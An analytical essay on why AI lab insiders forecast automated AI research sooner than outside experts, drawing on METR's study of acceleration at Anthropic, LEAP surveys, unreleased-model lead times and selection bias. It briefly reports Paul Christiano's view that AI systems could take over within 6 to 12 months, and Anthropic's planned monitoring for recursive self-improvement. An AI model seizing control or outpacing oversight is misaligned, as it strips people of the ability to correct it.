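Sceptics can reply that a trend in test scores may not carry over to research judgement. A test needs tasks that a computer can grade, and labs can train models on the same kind of task. METR admits that this makes it hard to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate performance on real work. Choosing which question to study, or noticing that a result is too good to be true, is much harder to grade. Scores could keep doubling while these abilities improve slowly, and the time-horizon chart wouldn't show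 the slow improvement.

But a sceptic who relies on this should be able to say what would count as progress in judgement. Two of Field and colleagues' interviewees did. A researcher at a large technology company would take an intelligence explosion more seriously if models got better at evaluating ideas in fields they hadn't trained on. The PhD student who doubted that AI would have groundbreaking ideas would be impressed by an AI that proposed a new approach to post-training and showed that it worked on a model with about 30 billion parameters. Results like these, and METR's measurements of the work inside Anthropic, would be more informative than another doubling of the time horizon.

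### How much of the gap comes from reasoning

One of LEAP's questions gives a rough way to separate the two kinds of disagreement. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The question is close to what METR measures, so a forecaster could answer it by extending METR's trend. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings. Counting from March 2026, the trend would reach eight hours in about September 2026 at the faster pace and at the start of 2027 at the slower one.

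The experts' date is at least three years later. Some may have answered before 8 May, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, and so used an older, lower figure. But even a one-hour horizon in April 2026, doubling every seven months, gives a date of early 2028. Research judgement can't explain much of the gap, because the question is about software tasks. It seems many of the experts either expected the trend to slow soon or didn't use it.

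That accounts for two or three years of disagreement about a milestone that is relatively easy to measure. The experts expect another 20 years to pass between these software tasks and AGI. Some of those years allow for occupations that have little to do with software, and some probably allow for bottlenecks that software tests don't capture, but LEAP's answers don't show how many years belong to each.

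Forecasters who take the trend seriously can still arrive at later dates than the labs do. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who helped create the time-horizon measure and wrote its list of limitations, built a simple eight-parameter forecasting model. According to METR, it predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development around 2032, about four years after OpenAI's target. By the bottleneck formula, the remaining 1% would still limit the total speed-up to 100 times.

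## Estimating how much unreleased models can explain

Frontier lab staff use models that the public hasn't seen yet, which may be why they expect automated research sooner. Whether this could produce a disagreement of months or decades depends on how long labs use their models before releasing them and what staff learn from using them. Staff can see how capable AI already is from using one model, and if they use several in a row, they can also see how fast it is improving.

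### What insiders know

Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal data. METR's list of what it received, which Zvi quotes, is a good guide to what a frontier lab knows that outsiders don't. It includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient training had become, the compute used in different areas, and spending on running agents. Anthropic also shared forecasts of how a future model would score. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive even for METR.

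Staff also know the lab's research plans, and they work with large numbers of agents every day. An engineer who hands work to 20 agents finds out where they get stuck. If they stop getting stuck there, she may notice months before the improvement appears in benchmark results.

But an ordinary employee doesn't see everything, because labs keep some teams' work secret from other teams, and may know little about what a rival is training. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive.

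The essay also estimates the value of inside information in months. Buck compares taking a job at a frontier lab with owning a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise learn over the next few months. He guesses that the ball would have to see 2.5 months ahead to be as useful as the job, and the median answer from lab staff he asked was similar.

That is tiny compared with a 22-year gap, but Buck was asking what would help him make AI go well, not what would help him predict when AI will automate research. He thinks the most valuable inside knowledge is about safety work, such as how labs train a model's character. He calls knowledge of what models can do "secondary", and thinks knowledge of technical advances has mattered least. A forecaster would probably rank these kinds of knowledge differently. Buck also talks to lab researchers all the time, and some tell him things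 that seem like leaks, so a professor without those contacts would gain more from joining a lab.

Inside information can move a forecast date later as well as earlier. According to the essay, OpenAI staff probably learned long before outsiders that more training on multi-step tasks wouldn't be enough for massive gains. Lab staff also get surprised by their own work, as seems to have happened with the success of ChatGPT.

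### How long labs have kept models to themselves

Buck and Anders give dates for two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and o1, and say that Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview a month after its staff began using it. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI had paused some of its internal work with GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). AFP reported that customer access began on 3 September (*OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The Indian Express gives the months in which Anthropic finished training three models that METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic hadn't released any of them when METR published its report on 5 November.

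| Model | Inside the lab | Outside the lab | Lead | What is inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Pre-training finished about August 2022 | Release in March 2023 | About 7 months | The August date, counted back from the release |
| o1 | Project existed by November 2023 | Release in September 2024 | About 10 months | That the early project was already informative |
| Claude Mythos Preview | In use from about March 2026 | Test results in April 2026 | About 1 month | The March date, counted back from the results |
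| GPT-6 Astra | In use by 7 August 2026 | First customers on 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days | That staff were using it before the pause |
| Model 2 | Training finished in July 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | 3 to 4 months so far | That staff could use it once training ended |
| Model 3 | Training finished in August or September 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | 1 to 3 months so far | As for Model 2 |
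| Model 4 | Training finished in September or October 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November | Up to 2 months so far | As for Model 2 |

Field and colleagues note that, by OpenAI's own account, it spent half a year testing GPT-4 and making it safer before the public got it, which fits a gap of about seven months between the end of pre-training and the release. Staff would have had only a raw version of the model at first.

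The gap for o1 is the longest and the hardest to interpret. OpenAI's project existed in November 2023 under the name Q\*, but that doesn't mean staff already had a model as good as the one it released ten months later. Still, an early result showing that the method worked could have changed someone's forecast.

The lead also depends on what evidence an outsider wants. For Mythos Preview, it was about a month for outsiders who relied on Anthropic's test results and about two months for those who wanted an independent measurement, because METR tested the model in March but didn't publish its time horizon until May. Anthropic had no plans to release the model publicly, so outsiders who wanted to try it themselves might have waited indefinitely.

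Six months is therefore a reasonable round figure for a long lead, and ten months is a generous one. Model 2's lead could still exceed either figure if Anthropic holds the model back long enough.

### How far an early look can move a forecast

Suppose two forecasters, one inside a frontier AI company and one outside, agree that the best models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index. They also agree that AI research will be automated when a model scores 28 points higher than today's best public model. The outsider divides 28 by 14 and expects automation in 24 months. The insider is already using the model that the public will get in six months, which scores 7 points higher than today's best public model. That leaves 21 points, so she expects automation in 18 months.

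They disagree by six months. If the milestone were 280 points away instead, he would say 20 years and she would say 19 and a half, which is the same gap. If he knows that labs are usually about six months ahead, he can subtract that himself.

If both groups extrapolate the same trend, seeing a model early moves a forecast by at most the length of the lead. Even o1's ten-month lead would explain less than 4% of the 22 years between OpenAI's target and the LEAP experts' median, and about 6% of the 15 years between Amodei's forecast and that of the surveyed researchers. Seeing a model early matters much more for disagreements about the next year or two.

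A model can also be better than the trend predicts, which moves the forecast further. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at around six hours, before METR published its measurement. That would have been six months of progress in two, putting the model four months ahead of the trend. Todd warned that a single result might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals. The company might also have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring future progress forward without speeding up later progress.

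METR then measured the time horizon of an early version of the model at 3.1 hours, about half of Todd's estimate. If the horizon doubles every four months, the difference amounts to four months of progress, which is nearly all of the model's apparent lead over the trend. An insider who relied on the other benchmarks could have shifted her forecast four months too early.

The two forecasters might not share a trend, however. Suppose a sceptic who believes that AI can't judge research ideas joins a lab and finds an unreleased model doing it well. She might reasonably move her forecast from 2050 to 2030. A few months later the lab releases the model, and her former colleagues can see the same thing. If they find it as convincing as she did, the gap between their forecasts closes.

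The gap between lab leaders and the people surveyed hasn't closed like that. Amodei gave his forecast of 2026 or 2027 in January 2025. By spring 2026, Anthropic had almost certainly released any important model it was holding back then, or other labs had released better ones. (Anthropic never released one model from 2022, according to The Indian Express, but public models surpassed it long ago.) Yet LEAP's experts still gave a median of 2050 for AGI that spring. LEAP asked different people a different question, so the comparison is imperfect, but a secret model from 2025 is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

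### When insiders know the rate

Information about speed can move a forecast much further than information about the current level. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), scores for Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If that pace holds,

time remaining = time remaining at the old rate / 1.9

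| Time remaining at the old rate | After seeing a model six months early | At 1.9 times the old rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 6 months | 6.3 months |
| 2 years | 18 months | 12.6 months |
| 5 years | 4.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 20 years | 19.5 years | 10.5 years |

Seeing a model six months early shifts a forecast by six months, whether the milestone is about a year away or 20 years away. Knowing the rate of progress shifts it by about the same amount for the nearer milestone, but by nine and a half years for the more distant one.

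In spring 2026, LEAP's median forecast for AGI was about 24 years away. Inside information would explain the most if the experts had assumed the old rate throughout. Correcting the rate would then bring their date forward to around the end of 2038, which would remove about half of the 22-year gap but leave their date nearly 11 years after OpenAI's target.

But the correction assumes that the faster pace lasts until the milestone arrives. If it lasted two years and then fell back, those two years would contain 3.8 years' worth of progress at the old rate, and AGI would come only 1.8 years sooner. One year of data from inside Anthropic can't show whether the pace will last another twelve years. Insiders have no private data about 2035, so they too would have to trust the trend to assume that it will. If the pace keeps rising, dividing by 1.9 shortens the forecast too little.

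The acceleration that METR measured also came too late to explain the oldest disagreement, because Amodei made his forecast nine months before October 2025. He may have noticed an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures sped up in 2024, around the time labs released the first reasoning models. Suppose Amodei knew in January 2025 that progress had already become 1.9 times as fast, and the surveyed researchers didn't. Their date for HLMI was 18 years away. Dividing by 1.9 would put it 9.5 years away, in roughly 2034, which is still seven years after the later of Amodei's two dates.

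### How secret the rate was

Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration using public data, although it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. By the time METR reported, Anthropic had also published an estimate of 1.7 for its recent models in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanies the model. METR's figure is higher because it adds data from unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

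The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 roughly measures what the unreleased models added, so someone who had read the system card already had most of the information about speed. A milestone 24 months away at the old rate would be 14.1 months away at 1.7 times that rate and 12.6 months away at 1.9 times, a difference of six weeks. For a milestone 20 years away at the old rate, the difference would be about 15 months.

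Outsiders knew less in August, when Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup of its research from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. A reader might have taken that to mean a factor of 1.2 or 1.8. If model progress had sped up by the same factor, a milestone 20 years away at the original pace would have been 16.7 or 11.1 years away.

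Staff don't know the exact figure either. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

One outside forecaster would radically shorten his timelines if he believed that the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic staff was real, but he considers this very unlikely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he takes a true fourfold gain to mean that AI helps as much as if every technical employee could do four hours' work in one, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Even working at Anthropic might not settle the question for him, because an employee who feels four times as fast may have sped up only the coding.

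### What changes the size of the advantage

Competition has made it harder for labs to hold back a good model. Buck and Anders think labs now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, and that OpenAI probably couldn't wait seven months again, as it did with GPT-4. Financial pressure to release came up in ten of Field and colleagues' interviews. One participant, a startup founder, said labs need to keep raising money and showing investors that revenue is growing.

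A lot of information about unreleased models also gets out of the labs. Anthropic published results for Mythos Preview without releasing the model, although Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* notes that the figures are unaudited. Interviewees expected leaks, and several mentioned a culture of boasting about what models can do. Buck says he often gets great gossip about one lab from friends at another. People who change jobs also take knowledge with them, but it goes out of date. If most leads are shorter than a year, someone who left a lab 18 months ago probably knows of no unreleased model that still matters.

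Other pressures could make these leads longer. Most of Field and colleagues' interviewees expected labs to reserve advanced research models for internal or government use, and gave mostly practical reasons. Releasing a model that speeds up research would help competitors, and serving it to customers would take up chips. One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a lab would lose money by renting that compute to customers for $200,000. It could instead sell a smaller model trained to imitate its best one, so the public would see steady progress but not the most capable model.

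Buck and Anders expect competition to shrink the information advantage in the short term. They think it could grow again if one lab's AI sped up research so much that the lab pulled far ahead, because that lab would have less need to release anything.

Even when a company fully releases a model, outsiders don't get the same experience with it as the company's own researchers. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, says that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public does. The figure is offhand, but few university groups could afford to use AI as heavily as OpenAI's researchers do. An academic with a small budget might learn that the model can fix a bug, but not what a thousand copies of it can do in a week.

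When progress is faster, outsiders also miss more of it during each month a model stays unreleased. At 1.9 times the old rate, a six-month lead contains as much progress as 11.4 months did before. That lead would still move a forecast by only six months, but outsiders would be judging AI by a model nearly a year behind at the old rate.

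## Testing the information explanation with METR's study of Anthropic

If lab staff expect automated research sooner because of what they see at work, outsiders who see the same things should move towards their views. METR's study of Anthropic is a rough test of this. From August to October 2026, a few METR researchers examined the company's internal data, and on 5 November they published their conclusions. Their own change of mind shows how seeing the data can affect an outsider's views, while other people's reactions show the effect of reading the conclusions without most of the data.

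METR's study falls well short of a proper experiment, because nobody picked the researchers at random and no comparison group spent the 11 weeks elsewhere. The researchers also spent that time among people who expect rapid progress, so they may have adopted some of their hosts' views as well as learning from the data.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

Anthropic has promised extra precautions for when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point and invited METR to look into the claim.

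METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the study, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Zvi reports that two Anthropic researchers, whom METR considered the company's best informed on the subject, collected data for METR and commented on the analysis. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, so it had to rely heavily on what the company provided, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

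METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free AI usage for the work. One METR researcher had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the researcher's work. Anthropic also kept some control over the scope. It dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion.

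METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI had "not yet" accelerated the company's research by a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

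So in August, Anthropic knew more than it had told the public about how fast research was going, but even Anthropic wasn't sure of the pace.

### METR's estimates and how firm they are

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. In the passages Zvi quotes, METR adds that it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

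The main evidence that METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for the choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other ways of doing the analysis, and that it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.

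METR suggests that the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Suppose the company's scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, which is 1.9 times its old pace. If the field as a whole had been gaining 14 points a year, Anthropic's new pace is only about 1.4 times the field's old pace, and some of the acceleration is Anthropic catching up.

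METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which makes the result more striking. Suppose, as my own illustrative assumption, that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growth in compute and that this half hasn't sped up. Progress from everything else must then be 2.8 times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. METR also writes, in the text that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, that a marked acceleration would be surprising because progress depends on compute and has diminishing returns.

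As for what replaced the missing compute, METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that none of these can explain why it has lasted.

People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting them. It can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". By that account, Anthropic had doubled its pace while its AI was still well short of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which could do all parts of AI research without people.

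METR also looked for anything that would stop progress over the next 12 months, such as limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### How staff can feel 12 times as productive when progress has only doubled

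Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, and more than six times the measured acceleration.

Both numbers could be right. By the bottleneck formula, if AI makes a share *p* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone,

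1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/12) = 1.9

which gives *p* ≈ 0.52. AI would be speeding up about half of the work, and the other half, such as waiting for a training run to finish, would take as long as ever.

But the formula can make almost any self-report fit. The table shows what happens with other answers that people have given.

| Productivity gain | Share of the work AI must speed up to give 1.9 | Total speed-up if the share is 52% |
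| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 95% | 1.3 |
| 4 times (Mythos Preview) | 63% | 1.6 |
| 6 times (Mythos 5) | 57% | 1.8 |
| 12 times (best internal model) | 52% | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 47% | 2.1 |

Any gain above 1.9 is consistent with METR's estimate for some share, so the fit is no evidence that 12 is right. The 52% share is also uncertain. Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimates to mean that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7 times, which would lower the share to 45%. If compute growth supplied half of earlier progress, research had to speed up 2.8 times, and the share rises to 70%.

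The 2.1 in the last row is barely above today's pace, so any forecast that progress will double again depends on AI taking over parts of research that it doesn't yet speed up.

The self-reports also have problems. METR's figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and it is an average, which a few enthusiasts can pull up. If nine people say 5 and one says 75, the average is 12. In Anthropic's more formal survey in March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was a fourfold boost from Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic itself thought the true figure was a bit lower. The rise from 4 to 12 therefore reflects both better models and a different kind of question. METR had already criticised the surveys in Anthropic's February risk report, recommending a bigger sample, different framing and finer answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted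 one missing answer as a negative answer.

The best-known reason to distrust such answers is a 2025 METR trial, described in IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for, and most developers chose the coding tool Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. It made them 19% slower, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

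A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but they thought it took 80, so they overestimated AI's help by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's reported 12-fold speedup is overestimated by the same factor, the true speedup is 8-fold, and AI would need to speed up 54% of the work instead of 52%. An error of that size would hardly matter here. But nobody knows whether people who report a 12-fold speedup are wrong by the same factor as people who report saving a fifth of their time.

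The trial is also old, given how quickly these models change. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents put the gain in the *value* of their work from AI at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and the gain in *speed* at 3 times. METR had expected speed to give the higher number. An engineer who makes ten charts in the time she used to spend on one hasn't produced ten times the value if she only needed one. Answering the same question about different dates, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR cautions that even these answers may be too high.

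Other evidence doesn't depend on how productive people feel. Anthropic reported that its developers were merging eight times as much code as before coding agents, though it said this almost certainly overstated the true gain. But Thomas Kwa argued in a July note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. I'd put more weight on Kwa's estimate than on the figure of 12, because his is based on records of merged code.

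### Who changed their minds

METR's researchers are the clearest test, because they saw the evidence that Anthropic kept from everyone else. According to Zvi, the team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. By the end, most of those on the project thought that progress had roughly doubled in speed, although significant disagreement remained. Inside data therefore changed these outsiders' view of the current pace, but METR didn't give a date for automated research.

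Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on her reading of the report and the company's policy.

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier after METR's report. On 16 August, Daniel Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Eli Lifland and colleagues call him the most bullish of the group, so the others presumably expected it later. Five days after the report, all of them forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They call an AI-driven acceleration of this size very unexpected and five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's date moved by at least a year, and the others' probably moved further.

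METR's estimate of speed isn't enough by itself to move the forecasts to 2027. On 10 November 2026, the end of 2028 was just under 26 months away. If progress is 1.7 times as fast as Kokotajlo had assumed, those 26 months become 15, which would end in February 2028. Even that date is too early if his earlier forecast already included some speed-up from AI, as it presumably did. For the forecasts to reach 2027, AI's contribution probably has to keep growing, so the new dates rely on METR's finding that no bottleneck was in sight, which METR itself wasn't confident about.

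Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, gave three days of talks after the report and recorded a podcast with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with AI systems potentially taking over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. His forecast is more about danger than research automation, so it is hard to compare with the AI Futures Project's dates.

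Zvi himself updated only slightly. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he hadn't expected others to be surprised. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months, so people who made large updates should have made them earlier.

He has a point about what was public, because two estimates didn't need METR's access. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads, and found that full automation was plausibly near by the end of 2027.

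METR's report moved people when Anthropic's own statements hadn't, partly because it added something new, an estimate of how much of the acceleration AI had caused. But I think much of the reason is trust. A speed-up of 1.5 in a company's system card may be careful measurement or marketing, and an outsider can't easily tell which. The same claim became harder to dismiss after METR had looked at the records. If I'm right, some of the apparent information gap between insiders and outsiders comes from outsiders discounting information they already have.

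### Why the report left others unconvinced

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had sent the company a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose only that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts, which a sceptic would most want to check. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

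Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat carried, he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and where it stands against its safety policy.

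Without the redacted evidence, readers have to decide how far to trust METR, and reasonable people can differ. Suppose a professor gives a 20% chance that AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace. She thinks METR would conclude this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. After reading the report, she should raise her probability to 50%. Her colleague agrees with her, except that he thinks researchers who choose to work at METR would reach this conclusion 40% of the time even if it were false. He should raise his probability only to 33%. They would need to see the redacted pages to come closer to agreement.

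The published evidence also comes from an index that Anthropic built and scored, using benchmarks that its models have increasingly mastered. The index favours tasks with checkable answers. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, relying on data from inside OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't released anything as detailed. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If Anthropic's workplace looks like OpenAI's, a doubling on the AECI could correspond to a much smaller change in what Anthropic's agents can do unaided. METR lists the index's focus on checkable tasks as one reason its estimate of the acceleration might be too high. It also notes that the estimate might be too low, since the index has sometimes grown more slowly than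 AI's effects in the world.

Some support comes from outside Anthropic. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on METR's tests of public models. They found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and are increasingly hard to measure. This evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic's redactions, but it covers only what models can do, so it can't show how much they speed up a lab.

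Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, but later decided that people were updating their views too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) makes two arguments relevant to the forecasts.

He thinks compute for experiments is a likely driver of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but labs also use chips to test ideas. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips for experiments from late 2025, they could have found improvements faster without help from AI. AI's share of the acceleration would then be smaller than 80%. This would matter a lot for extrapolation, because better AI can help build still better AI, whereas more chips cost more money every time.

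He also argues that even if every number in the report were right, it couldn't show whether it is easy for AI to get from SAR to matching or exceeding top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will reach that point by the end of 2027. People with long timelines often doubt this step because AI may need slow-to-collect data from fields outside AI research. METR instead studied how fast Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks.

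I find this argument convincing, and it applies to LEAP, whose AGI question covers far more than AI research. An expert on that panel could accept METR's whole report, bring her date for automated AI research forward to 2028, and leave her AGI date at 2050 without contradicting herself.

### How far this reaches beyond forecasters who already expected it soon

The people who moved their dates were already close to the labs' timelines. Kokotajlo's previous date, the end of 2028, was only nine months after OpenAI's target. He and his co-authors didn't simply adopt the labs' public dates, since their new dates are earlier. They now expect SAR, which needs no supervision, before OpenAI's deadline for a supervised AI researcher, and they give it a better chance in 2027 than Jack Clark gave in May to an AI-built successor. Seeing more of the evidence has led some outsiders to expect automated research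 sooner than insiders publicly do, though insiders may privately expect it sooner than they say.

METR's findings shifted the forecasts of people who already took the trend seriously by a year or more. That is a large change for a milestone two years away, but small compared with the 22 years between OpenAI's target and LEAP's median. Information also wasn't the only cause of the shift, since METR supplied credibility as well as data, and some of these forecasters may have been reacting to each other.

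It is unclear whether surveyed academics would revise their forecasts as much, because the AI Impacts, LEAP and Cybernews forecasts all predate METR's report. An academic who had been assuming the old pace has more to learn from the report than Kokotajlo did, and might revise her forecast by many years. One who expects a bottleneck after research automation, or who distrusts evidence she can't inspect, might not revise hers at all. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this fairly easily by showing METR's findings to a random half of its panel and then asking everyone for their dates.

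## Testing whether believers in fast progress join the labs

METR's researchers changed their minds after seeing Anthropic's data, but many lab staff may have expected fast progress before they saw anything private. People who think AI will soon automate research are probably more likely to apply to a frontier lab, and perhaps also to get an offer and stay. If so, lab staff would give earlier dates than academics even on their first day at work. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees suspected this selection effect.

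### How a gap can open without inside information

Imagine 100 researchers who have read the same papers and used the same public models. They disagree about when AI research will be automated, and those who expect it sooner are more likely to join a lab.

| Expected wait | Researchers | Chance of joining | Join a lab | Stay at a university |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 25 | 40% | 10 | 15 |
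| 12 years | 50 | 10% | 5 | 45 |
| 30 years | 25 | 2% | 0.5 (on average) | 24.5 |
| Median wait | 12 years | | 4 years | 12 years |

Anyone who surveyed both groups afterwards would find an eight-year gap between the medians, though nobody had learned anything inside a lab.

Smaller differences at each step can multiply to produce the fourfold difference between 40% and 10%. If early believers are twice as likely to apply, 1.4 times as likely to get an offer and 1.4 times as likely to stay, they are about four times as likely to become long-serving staff. The example doesn't need a difference that large, because the joiners' median would be 4 years as long as more than 22% of the early believers joined.

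Selection weakens when a lab hires more widely. With joining chances of 40%, 30% and 20%, the joiners' median would be 12 years, the same as everyone else's. Labs that have grown to thousands of people may have widened their hiring in this way, so their newer staff could be less unusual than their founders. Someone who starts a company to build AGI presumably thought it was feasible before the company had any secrets.

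AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that a person's timeline depends partly on knowledge and partly on traits such as general optimism. If optimism draws people into a field, its experts will expect success sooner than equally well-informed people chosen at random. AI Impacts adds that this matters only where forecasts rest on personal judgement, since outsiders can check an explicit calculation. An academic can check a lab researcher's arithmetic about doubling times, but the belief that longer time horizons will lead to automated research is harder to check, so selection bias is a greater concern there.

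### What surveys at AGI conferences found

The best evidence that groups select for early dates comes from older surveys of people who work on AGI specifically.

In 2012 and 2013, 170 people responded to a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of the 170 came from one AGI conference and typically gave earlier dates than the other respondents. Of the conference's delegates, 64% responded, compared with 31% of everyone invited. These figures imply that the delegates were about a fifth of the people invited but 42% of those who replied.

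Walsh repeated the question in 2017 with 200 authors from general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. Their medians were 2061 and 2065, more than 20 years later than Müller and Bostrom's. The surveys were about four years apart and offered different answer options, so the mix of people may not explain the whole difference. Walsh also asked 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing AI, and their median was 2039, so an early forecast doesn't require specialist knowledge.

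Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, made a more careful comparison. In the summer of 2018 they invited randomly chosen attendees of two mainstream conferences and one on human-level AI, which included the annual AGI conference. They asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. After adjusting for job, region and gender, they found that attendees of the human-level AI conference expected to wait roughly half as long as mainstream attendees in all but the easiest scenario. If a mainstream attendee expected a single system to manage 99% of tasks in 50 years, a similar person at the other conference would expect it in about 23.

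Academics, engineers and executives gave broadly similar dates once Gruetzemacher and colleagues accounted for which conference they had attended. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed authors from two leading conferences in 2019, also found no clear difference between academics and others. It estimated that academics expected a wait about 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 16% shorter to 69% longer. Six years after that survey, LEAP found no systematic split between industry and other experts.

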